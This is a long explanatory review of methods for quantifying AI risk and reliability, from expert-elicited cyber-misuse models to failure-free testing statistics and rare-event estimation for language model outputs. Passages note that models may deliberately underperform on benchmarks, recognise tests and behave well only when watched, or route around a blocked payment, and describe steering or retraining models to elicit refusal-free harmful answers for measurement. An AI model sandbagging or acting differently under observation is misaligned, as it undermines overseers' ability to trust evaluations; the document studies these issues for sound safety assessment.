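*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

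The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims. Experts estimated the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. Multiplying these estimates is correct if an attacker can reach a stage only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. Otherwise, each estimate would have to account for the whole history of the attack.

The evidence about AI came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One, now more than a year out of date, was the best published performance as of October 2025, when the leading results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was an AI that could solve every task.

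Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. To save time, the analysts didn't ask about stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. AI can raise the success rate of such a stage by a factor of at most 1.18, but leaving out four such stages could miss nearly a doubling of risk.

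For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked them for implausible values.

Expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than at the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased most for amateur phishing. Risk was significantly higher still with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

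Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest is an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty. The mean of a PERT distribution is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a ransom has a most likely value of $1 million, bounds of $0.5 million and $13.5 million, and a mean of $3 million. If a simulated expert lowers only the upper bound, to $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the calculated damage could fall even where they expected AI to make no difference.

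For one ransomware scenario, both human experts and a language model gave estimates. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply in the risk equation, so halving all three of its quantities reduces the total to one eighth. Some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the model's.

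This is a serious weakness, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on the language model alone. It also affects the finding that no factor dominates, since the number of attackers and the damage they do may matter more than they appear to in the results if the language model underestimates quantities in the other scenarios too. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

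The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no safeguards that might stop them, and they leave out defenders who adopt AI themselves. These assumptions tend to raise the estimates. But the experts gave their uncertainty about averages, so the estimates probably understate rare, very large losses.

### Bands instead of point values

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid precise probabilities. They argue that nobody can derive one for an unprecedented event, but that an assessor may still be able to choose the right order of magnitude. Their method, provided as a spreadsheet, covers harms to society from general-purpose AI.

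An assessor breaks a scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each step given the previous ones. In a simple case, the steps are that the AI has a dangerous capability, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. The assessor then assigns the whole scenario to one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty and the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The six severity levels range from one death or $10 million in damage to 500 million deaths or $400 trillion.

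A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If several people assess the same system, they first work independently and then compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely. The method keeps the highest estimate that remains after this discussion. For each group of scenarios, it reports the highest risk level instead of an average.

The payment company's losses would probably be too small for the severity scale, but its figures show how the likelihood bands work. The fault tree gives a wrong payment a probability of 6 in a million, and the Bayesian network gives 15 in a million. These fall in neighbouring bands, which meet at 10 in a million. However, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the probability over a whole assessment period, such as a year. Over a year, at least one wrong payment is almost certain under both models, so both get the highest level, even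 though the fault tree implies six wrong payments and the Bayesian network 15.

Probability bands also don't remove the problem of combining uncertain steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, their product can be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range covers three bands, and the assessor still has to choose one. The published scale also has no level for probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

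The approach is most useful for comparing scenarios whose risks differ by a factor of 100 or more. It would do little to help the company decide whether to buy a better checker.

### How far to trust the numbers

Jackson, Raman and colleagues held their workshop with 22 experts to discuss the open problems in AI risk models. Their paper is a good source on these problems, but it isn't a neutral review, because two of its authors, Murray and Jackson, have each led work on one of the two methods it compares.

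Many participants doubted that the available data justify detailed models. A large network can give a false sense of accuracy if its results depend heavily on poorly supported inputs. The usual reply is to aim for an order of magnitude and report the uncertainty. This helps if the reported range includes the main sources of error, but a Monte Carlo range covers only the inputs that the analyst treated as uncertain. In the payment network, the range of 11 to 19 would be the same if the analyst had forgotten duplicate invoices.

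The benchmark scores in the cyber models have a similar problem. They can be too low because the testers didn't draw out all of an AI's abilities, or because the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such an error would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and that its probability would outweigh any other parameter if they added it to the model.

Putting explicit numbers in a model makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand.

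The experts' judgement is another weak point. Experts who are far from the group's view should generally give wider ranges, since the others may know something they don't. In the ransomware study, the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Experts who pass these consistency checks can still be wrong.

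Workshop participants suggested adding skilled forecasters, who are easier to find than people who know both AI and a particular risk. Participants were divided on using language models to simulate experts. The models are cheap and fast, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, especially as models become better at recognising evaluations.

Murray and colleagues tested the human review process by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model and sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. In one case they had raised a stage's chance of success from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. The result is encouraging but limited, because they tested only one expert and had warned that person that some values might be false, which ordinary reviewers wouldn't expect.

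The number of parameters grows quickly, and the number of possible links between them grows faster. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling every link isn't practical either, since each one needs its own estimate.

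Sensitivity analysis helps an analyst choose which inputs to estimate carefully, by changing one input at a time and observing the result. In the payment network, doubling the checker's miss rate on clear invoices adds 1.35 wrong payments a year, while doubling it on hard invoices adds 12.65. The company can therefore accept a rough figure for clear invoices and concentrate its tests on hard ones. However, the method can't reveal a missing variable, so an analyst who left difficulty out of the network would not see this difference.

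Validation is the hardest problem for catastrophic risks. Analysts have no record of AI-caused catastrophes to check a predicted rate against, and they can't wait for one because the models are meant to help prevent catastrophes. Participants proposed testing parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial can measure how much AI helps novices with one stage of an attack, and analysts can compare the result with the experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues want to publish such predictions before the trials take place. One of their ransomware models already predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and security companies could check this.

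Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of total damage but rank the same safeguard first, the ranking may be sound enough to act on. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same experts, benchmarks or scenarios, because they can then contain the same mistakes. Since any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, many of these estimates are effectively lower bounds. A company can use them to help decide which safeguard to add first, but not to show that total risk is below a threshold.

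The payment company can check its models against an audit. Suppose a thorough audit finds 13 wrong payments in a year. If the yearly numbers vary purely by chance around each model's average, that result has a probability of about 0.096 under the Bayesian network, which predicts 15, and about 0.005 under the fault tree, which predicts six. The result is about 18 times as probable under the network, so it is evidence for the network over the fault tree.

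## What failure-free tests can show

An audit can test these models because wrong payments happen several times a year. For a rarer failure, the company may have only a long series of tests in which it never occurred.

Suppose the company now lets the agent update suppliers' addresses in the payee record. Staff worry that the agent might overwrite an account number while changing an address (event F). Like any other error in the record, F is enough on its own to cause a wrong payment. Staff run the agent on 3,000 test invoices, and F doesn't occur.

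### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of F per invoice. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that could still plausibly produce a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n failure-free tests, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

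The 3,000 tests therefore give a bound of 0.001. At a million payments a year, that still allows up to 1,000 overwritten account numbers a year. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests, or three years' worth of invoices. A script can check for event F by comparing the record before and after each test. For the same bound on misread invoices, a person might have to check each answer, which would take 50,000 hours at one minute per invoice.

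The 95% means only that if p were above the bound, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that p is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the company believed about p before the tests.

### The table in IEC 61508

An annex to IEC 61508 lists how much failure-free experience existing software needs, and Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with level 4 the strictest. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give figures ten times lower for the same levels. Both sets follow the rule of three. The annex's figures are enough to show that a function meets the lower limit of its band, while Ladkin and Littlewood's show only that it meets the upper limit, which is all the level requires. These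 are the numbers for functions that act on demand, at 95% confidence:

| SIL | Failure probability per demand | Demands to show the lower limit (IEC 61508) | Demands to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Even the largest figure is a tenth of the three million failure-free tests needed to show a failure probability of one in a million. For functions that run continuously, the strictest limit is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To show that a function meets this limit, the annex requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

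Ladkin and Littlewood warn developers against simply entering their operating hours in such a table. They describe a client who offers 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system as proof that it meets level 3. Each run of that system, from start-up to shutdown, is a single trial with a very long input that will almost certainly never recur.

The rule-of-three bound also assumes that somebody detected every failure. If staff notice only half the failures, at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, the tests give no bound for it.

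### How the prior affects the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents the analyst's beliefs about p before the tests. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then n failure-free tests change b to b + n and leave a as it was. The mean becomes

a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, the prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests the mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.00033, and p has a 95% probability of being below about 0.001. This prior therefore gives nearly the same bound as the rule of three.

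Other priors can give quite different answers. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three priors with the same mean, one failure in 10,000. The table gives the probability under each prior that p is no more than one in 10,000, before any tests and after 10,000 tests without a failure.

| a | b | Before the tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
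|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 83% | 98% |

The prior in the last row puts most of its weight very close to zero and a little on much larger values. Given the same test results, an analyst who started with this prior would accept the system at the 95% level, while analysts who started with the other two would want more tests.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

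Few engineers could defend an exact prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that p is no more than one in 100,000. The requirement is one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 75% of its weight at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. A system there fails the requirement but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is

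0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

which is 88% after 10,000 tests and 98% after 30,000.

This caution can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a system has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With the prior a = b = 1, supporting the claim takes 4,602 failure-free demands. They then keep only the weights that this prior puts on three ranges of failure probability, which are below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior with those weights requires 46,861 demands. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, on the cautious assumption that fixing the fault made the software no more reliable.

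The additional tests protect against a badly chosen shape for the prior, but not against a mistaken belief. If the assessor had no good reason for the initial 75%, the final 98% is equally unfounded.

### A range of priors for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HIP-LLM, a method that uses many priors at once. It sorts a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. Subdomains of the same domain share a prior, so results on one kind of coding task also affect the estimate for another. The domains are independent. The method combines the estimates using each task type's share of the operational profile.

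In HIP-LLM, analysts give a range for each parameter of the prior instead of a single value, and the result is a range of distributions. In a simulation of 1,900 tasks with a true success probability of 0.586, the medians ran from 0.574 to 0.582, and the widest 90% interval was 0.545 to 0.610. A simple beta prior gave a median of 0.578 and an interval of 0.549 to 0.606. HIP-LLM was no more accurate in this test, but it showed that the choice of prior mattered little, because the simulated data contained hundreds of failures. The choice would matter far more for a failure that never appeared in the tests.

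HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure. If the success probability per task is s, the chance of n successes in a row is s^n. An agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly has a 37% chance of handling the next 1,000 without an error. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a different model.

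### The limit on what testing can establish

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that testing alone can't establish extreme reliability. Suppose an observer has no prior view of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

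t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer who wants a one-half chance that the program will run another billion hours without failure must therefore first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A stronger prior can reduce the amount of failure-free testing needed, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and there is time to test it for only 1,000. They worked out which priors would justify that conclusion after a test with no failures. Before the test began, the program already had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours under one of these priors and a 49.9% chance under another.

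They also consider whether other evidence could justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous products, an observer with no earlier view of the method should give the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far too low for a safety-critical system. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total test time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

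The argument concerns what engineers can know before a system is deployed, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems, such as American telephone switches, have proved extremely reliable in use. The limit is less severe for AI components than for aircraft computers, because model calls are short and thousands can run at once. A company might manage three million tests, but a bound of one in a billion would require three billion, and at that level even small departures from the assumptions behind the rule of three can invalidate the result.

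### Tests that depend on one another

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a second parameter, λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals p, the probability of failure on a single test, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 will pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

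Milder dependence between tests also makes a failure-free result weaker evidence. That system has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the chance rises to 74%. The 30,000 tests then provide only about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. Test invoices can easily depend on one another, for example if staff generate all of them from 200 templates.

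Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who is unsure whether the tests are independent, and who allows a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate with successes. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. With so many clean tests, it becomes hard to dismiss the possibility that the system is unreliable but the tests are too easy or nobody is detecting the failures. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that clean tests are generally a bad sign. But past a certain point, the company would learn more by examining its tests than by running another million.

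### Changes in the inputs or the model

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must have the same distribution as those in the tests, not just a similar one. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination doesn't appear in the operating records, but if a new user's data occasionally includes it, the software will stop performing its function.

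How closely the distributions must match depends on the failure probability being claimed. Suppose the tests left out some kinds of input, and these make up a share e of the inputs in use. In the worst case the agent fails on all of them, and the failure probability is about p + e. If e is one in 10,000, this hardly affects a claim of one failure in 100, but if the claim is one in a million, the true probability could be about 100 times higher.

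Larger changes in the mix of inputs can alter even a rough estimate. In tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 91% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55% of another. Its overall success rate would fall from 87% to 59% if the share of questions from the harder set rose from 10% to 90%.

The model must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor note that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the same hardware, and that any change restarts the count unless engineers can show it makes no difference. If the payment company's supplier replaces the model every six months, each version handles about 500,000 payments. Even with no failures, that would give an upper bound on the failure rate of only six in a million. A new prompt or tool can also change the agent's behaviour, so it should restart the count.

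### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Jackson and colleagues note that models are becoming better at this. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the tests and never fails in those, but fails with probability p in the other tests and in real use. Only n(1 − s) of the tests then provide any evidence about p, and the bound becomes

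3 / (n(1 − s))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests (s = 0.9), three million clean tests give a bound of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. That could happen if all the tests share a telltale feature, such as invented supplier names or a bank that never replies.

The effect depends on the kind of failure. A smudged digit is probably just as hard to read in a test as in real use, but a model that has to choose between reporting a blocked payment and finding a way around the block might well choose differently if it thinks someone is watching. Measuring s is difficult because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The company can reduce the problem by running the agent on live invoices and holding back its payments and record changes until staff have checked them.

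Models can also mistake real systems for part of a simulation, as happened in the Anthropic incidents. Good behaviour in situations that a model believes are real therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every real situation.

### Recording a failure that nobody has seen

After 3,000 clean tests, an analyst may be tempted to record event F as impossible. In the Boolean model, this means setting f to 0 in

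φ = 1 − (1 − abc)(1 − d)(1 − f)

which removes the cut set {F}, even though the tests are compatible with 1,000 such failures a year. The analyst should leave f at 1 unless something actually prevents the failure, such as database permissions that let the agent change addresses and nothing else.

Entering zero for F in the fault tree is the same mistake. The tree then predicts six wrong payments a year, compared with about 1,006 using the rule-of-three bound of 0.001 and about 339 using the mean of 1/3,002. The figures differ so much because 3,000 tests are too few to estimate F precisely. An analyst who uses a Bayesian network can enter the whole beta distribution for F and keep that uncertainty in the result.

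The opposite error is to count the same uncertainty several times. If staff look for ten kinds of failure in the same 3,000 tests and find none, the bound of 0.001 covers all ten together. Entering 0.001 for each kind would give a total of 0.01, which is ten times the bound from the tests.

A failure probability of exactly zero is a strong claim that needs its own evidence. In Salako and Zhao's example of a reactor protection system, the software is simple enough that it may contain no faults, and the assessor is 70% confident before testing that it contains none. If the assessor also allows a 5% chance that failures cluster, even an unlimited number of failure-free tests raises the conservative confidence that the system meets its requirement to only about 93%. Salako and Zhao don't apply this reasoning about fault-free software to self-driving cars, because they don't expect machine-learning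 software to be free of faults. An engineer at the payment company could perhaps argue that a few lines of permission code have zero probability of failure, but couldn't argue this for the agent.

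## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The 3,000 clean tests of event F, in which the agent overwrites a supplier's account number, recorded only that F didn't occur, not how likely it was. The agent may have had a one in 10,000 chance of overwriting the number on one invoice and a one in a trillion chance on another, and both tests count as passes. Engineers who can measure such small probabilities can estimate how often F will occur without waiting for it.

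Repeating the tests takes too long, because estimating a probability p with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100/p runs, or 100 million if p is one in a million. If the failure consists of one exact text, such as a command that writes a particular wrong number, software can calculate its probability without sampling by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. This method doesn't suit most failures, because they can take many forms.

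The methods below estimate two quantities. The first is f(x), the chance of failure on a single input x. The second is the average of f(x) over the operational profile, Σ_x q(x) f(x).

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

In a large deployment, much of the risk may come from a few inputs on which the model is unusually likely to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst of many thousands of inputs will be from measurements on at most 1,000. They convert each input's failure probability p into a score

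ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p but has no upper limit, so no forecast score can correspond to a probability above 1.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent scores approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of inputs scoring above ψ falls exponentially at the top end:

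ln(share above ψ) ≈ α − βψ

They fit α and β to the ten highest scores and extend the line to higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n inputs, (α + ln n)/β. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

In terms of probabilities, the line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose the company measures the probability of F on 1,000 invoices. The probability exceeds 10^−6 on one invoice in 100 and 10^−4 on one in 1,000. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

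| Number of invoices | Exponent | Probability of F on the riskiest one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

This curve gives F an average probability of about 1.3 in a million across all invoices. Roughly nine tenths of that average comes from invoices riskier than the one-in-1,000 level, where the company has almost no measurements. The forecast is also sensitive to its inputs. Halving the second measurement would give the riskiest invoice in a million a probability of 0.026, and doubling it would give 0.136.

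Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. They defined failure as the tested model producing a fixed sentence that contained a key fact. They tested Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, and their base models. They forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

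The Gumbel forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the measurements. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than two orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

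The method can also use the OR-gate formula to forecast the chance of at least one failure in n requests. Forecasts from 1,000 requests to as many as 500,000 were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Errors were much smaller, 0.17 orders of magnitude for the riskiest request, in a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a key term as a failure. But that test estimated each probability from 100 to 500 sampled answers, so it worked only for failures common enough to appear in those samples.

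All these forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the measurements, and the measured and forecast requests came from the same source. If a new supplier sends a kind of invoice that was absent from the company's 1,000, the fitted line does not account for it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates f(x) for a single input by making the failure common and then correcting for having done so. Engineers alter the model so that it fails often, sample k outputs from the altered model, and count each failure at a reduced weight:

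estimate of f(x) = (1/k) Σ_i h(y_i) × p(y_i) / u(y_i)

Here y_i is an output, p(y_i) is its probability under the original model, u(y_i) is its probability under the altered model, and h(y_i) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose that on one invoice the agent can overwrite the account number in two ways. It copies a number from the foot of the page with probability 0.00002, or it clears the field and fills it in wrongly with probability 0.00008, so f(x) is 0.0001. In 1,000 samples from the original agent, the company would most likely see neither mistake. An altered agent makes the two mistakes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002, since 0.00002/0.1 and 0.00008/0.4 both equal 0.0002. In 1,000 samples from the altered agent,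 about 500 are failures, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

A different alteration could give a dangerously misleading estimate. Suppose it raises the probability of the copying mistake to 0.5 but lowers that of the clearing mistake to one in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the sample contains about 500 copying mistakes, each with a weight of 0.00004, and no clearing mistakes. The estimate is then 0.00002, which is five times too low. In the remaining attempt, a single clearing mistake appears with a weight of 80, and the estimate is about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The estimates would still average to the true value over all attempts, but the company makes only one. It would most likely see hundreds of failures with identical weights and no sign that it had missed most of the risk.

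The weights are harder to control when outputs are long, because each weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the tokens. If the original model's probability for each of 50 tokens is 1.1 times the altered model's, the weight is 1.1^50, or about 117. For an agent that makes several model calls, the product includes the tokens from every call.

### Steering and retraining the model

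In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model by steering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They find the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove it while the model runs, which makes the model less likely to refuse. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the questions.

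The researchers tried this on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, with 313 harmful questions. With sampling off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling came close to the probabilities estimated from those 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

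The reference figures are rough for failures with a probability near one in 10,000, since such a failure occurs only once on average in 10,000 answers. Even ten failures would give a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues exclude questions for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure, so their comparison doesn't test the method on rarer failures, although they report estimates as low as five in a trillion. They also use another language model to classify answers as harmful. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone could produce an estimate of about one in 10,000.

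*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, retrains the model instead, and needs no initial examples of the failure. At each step, the altered model generates outputs and is trained to raise a substitute score that should increase as the failure becomes more likely. A penalty limits how far its token probabilities move from the original model's, and grows if the weights become too uneven. For event F, the substitute could be the probability of any command that writes to the account-number field, because every overwrite requires one. A substitute that covered only copying mistakes would lead to the five-fold underestimate above, and the penalty couldn't correct it.

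Yang and colleagues tested this on two small, old models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Most of their 319 events consisted of a chosen token appearing somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. These aren't real failures, but their true probabilities can be calculated precisely from the model's token probabilities, even when the token never appears in a sample.

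For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method reduced computing time about 950-fold. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

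Training takes more computation than it saves when the failure is fairly common. The table gives results, for the same accuracy target, on outputs in which three chosen words had to appear in a set order.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
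| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

In the first row, the method used about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling. Savings were smaller still when the three words could appear in any order, because the altered model had to cover more ways the event could happen. Real failures can usually happen in many ways, and their substitute scores are likely to be less exact than the probability of a chosen word. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model can't use either unless the supplier cooperates.

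### Splitting promising partial outputs

Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, leaves the model unchanged and redistributes the sampling effort. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many outputs at once and pause them at checkpoints. They group the partial outputs by how likely each seems to end in failure, then copy some from small groups where failure seems likely and drop some from large groups where it seems unlikely. Each group keeps its total weight, which is divided equally among its members.

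Suppose the agent begins 1,000 outputs, each with a weight of 0.001. At the checkpoint, ten of them have opened the account-number field. The software replaces these ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It cuts the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 1% of the copies that opened the field end in an overwrite, the company sees about five failures, and the estimated probability of an overwrite is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001. Without the copying, it would expect only 0.1 failures from the original ten outputs.

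The estimate is correct on average no matter how the software groups the outputs, but poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs. If an output from the unpromising group ends in an overwrite, it alone adds 0.00198 to the estimate, about 20 times the true probability. If no output opens the field before the checkpoint, the estimate will probably be zero.

Liu and colleagues grouped partial outputs by the model's activations early in the text and by a failure score later, when there was more text to score. They first tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a very small model. For one story opening, about a million plain samples gave a probability of 0.0000124. With about 14,000 samples per run, the best version averaged 0.0000129 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.00002, larger than the estimate. This version was about twice as efficient as plain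 sampling. Grouping by the failure score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling.

In the same test, their implementation of the steering method had a standard deviation of 0.000037, while plain sampling with that budget would have had about 0.000029. The tenfold saving that Angell and colleagues reported therefore doesn't carry over to every task.

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B involved much more common failures, with probabilities from 0.0025 to 0.038 in the three categories of harmful request that the main results cover. The mean estimates differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%. In two of the three categories, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as they would with plain sampling using the same number of samples (1,024), but five runs per method are too few to measure this well.

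Weighted ensembles have an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from 0.000044 to 0.00029. When they reused the existing samples, the two methods that had aimed at the original failure gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensembles that used activations were within about 2%. The low estimates reflect the same problem of missed failure regions, because the altered models had rarely produced stories that counted as toxic only under the new definition. The payment company would have this problem if it first counted only wrong account numbers as failures and later counted blank ones too.

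### Failures that concentrate in particular inputs

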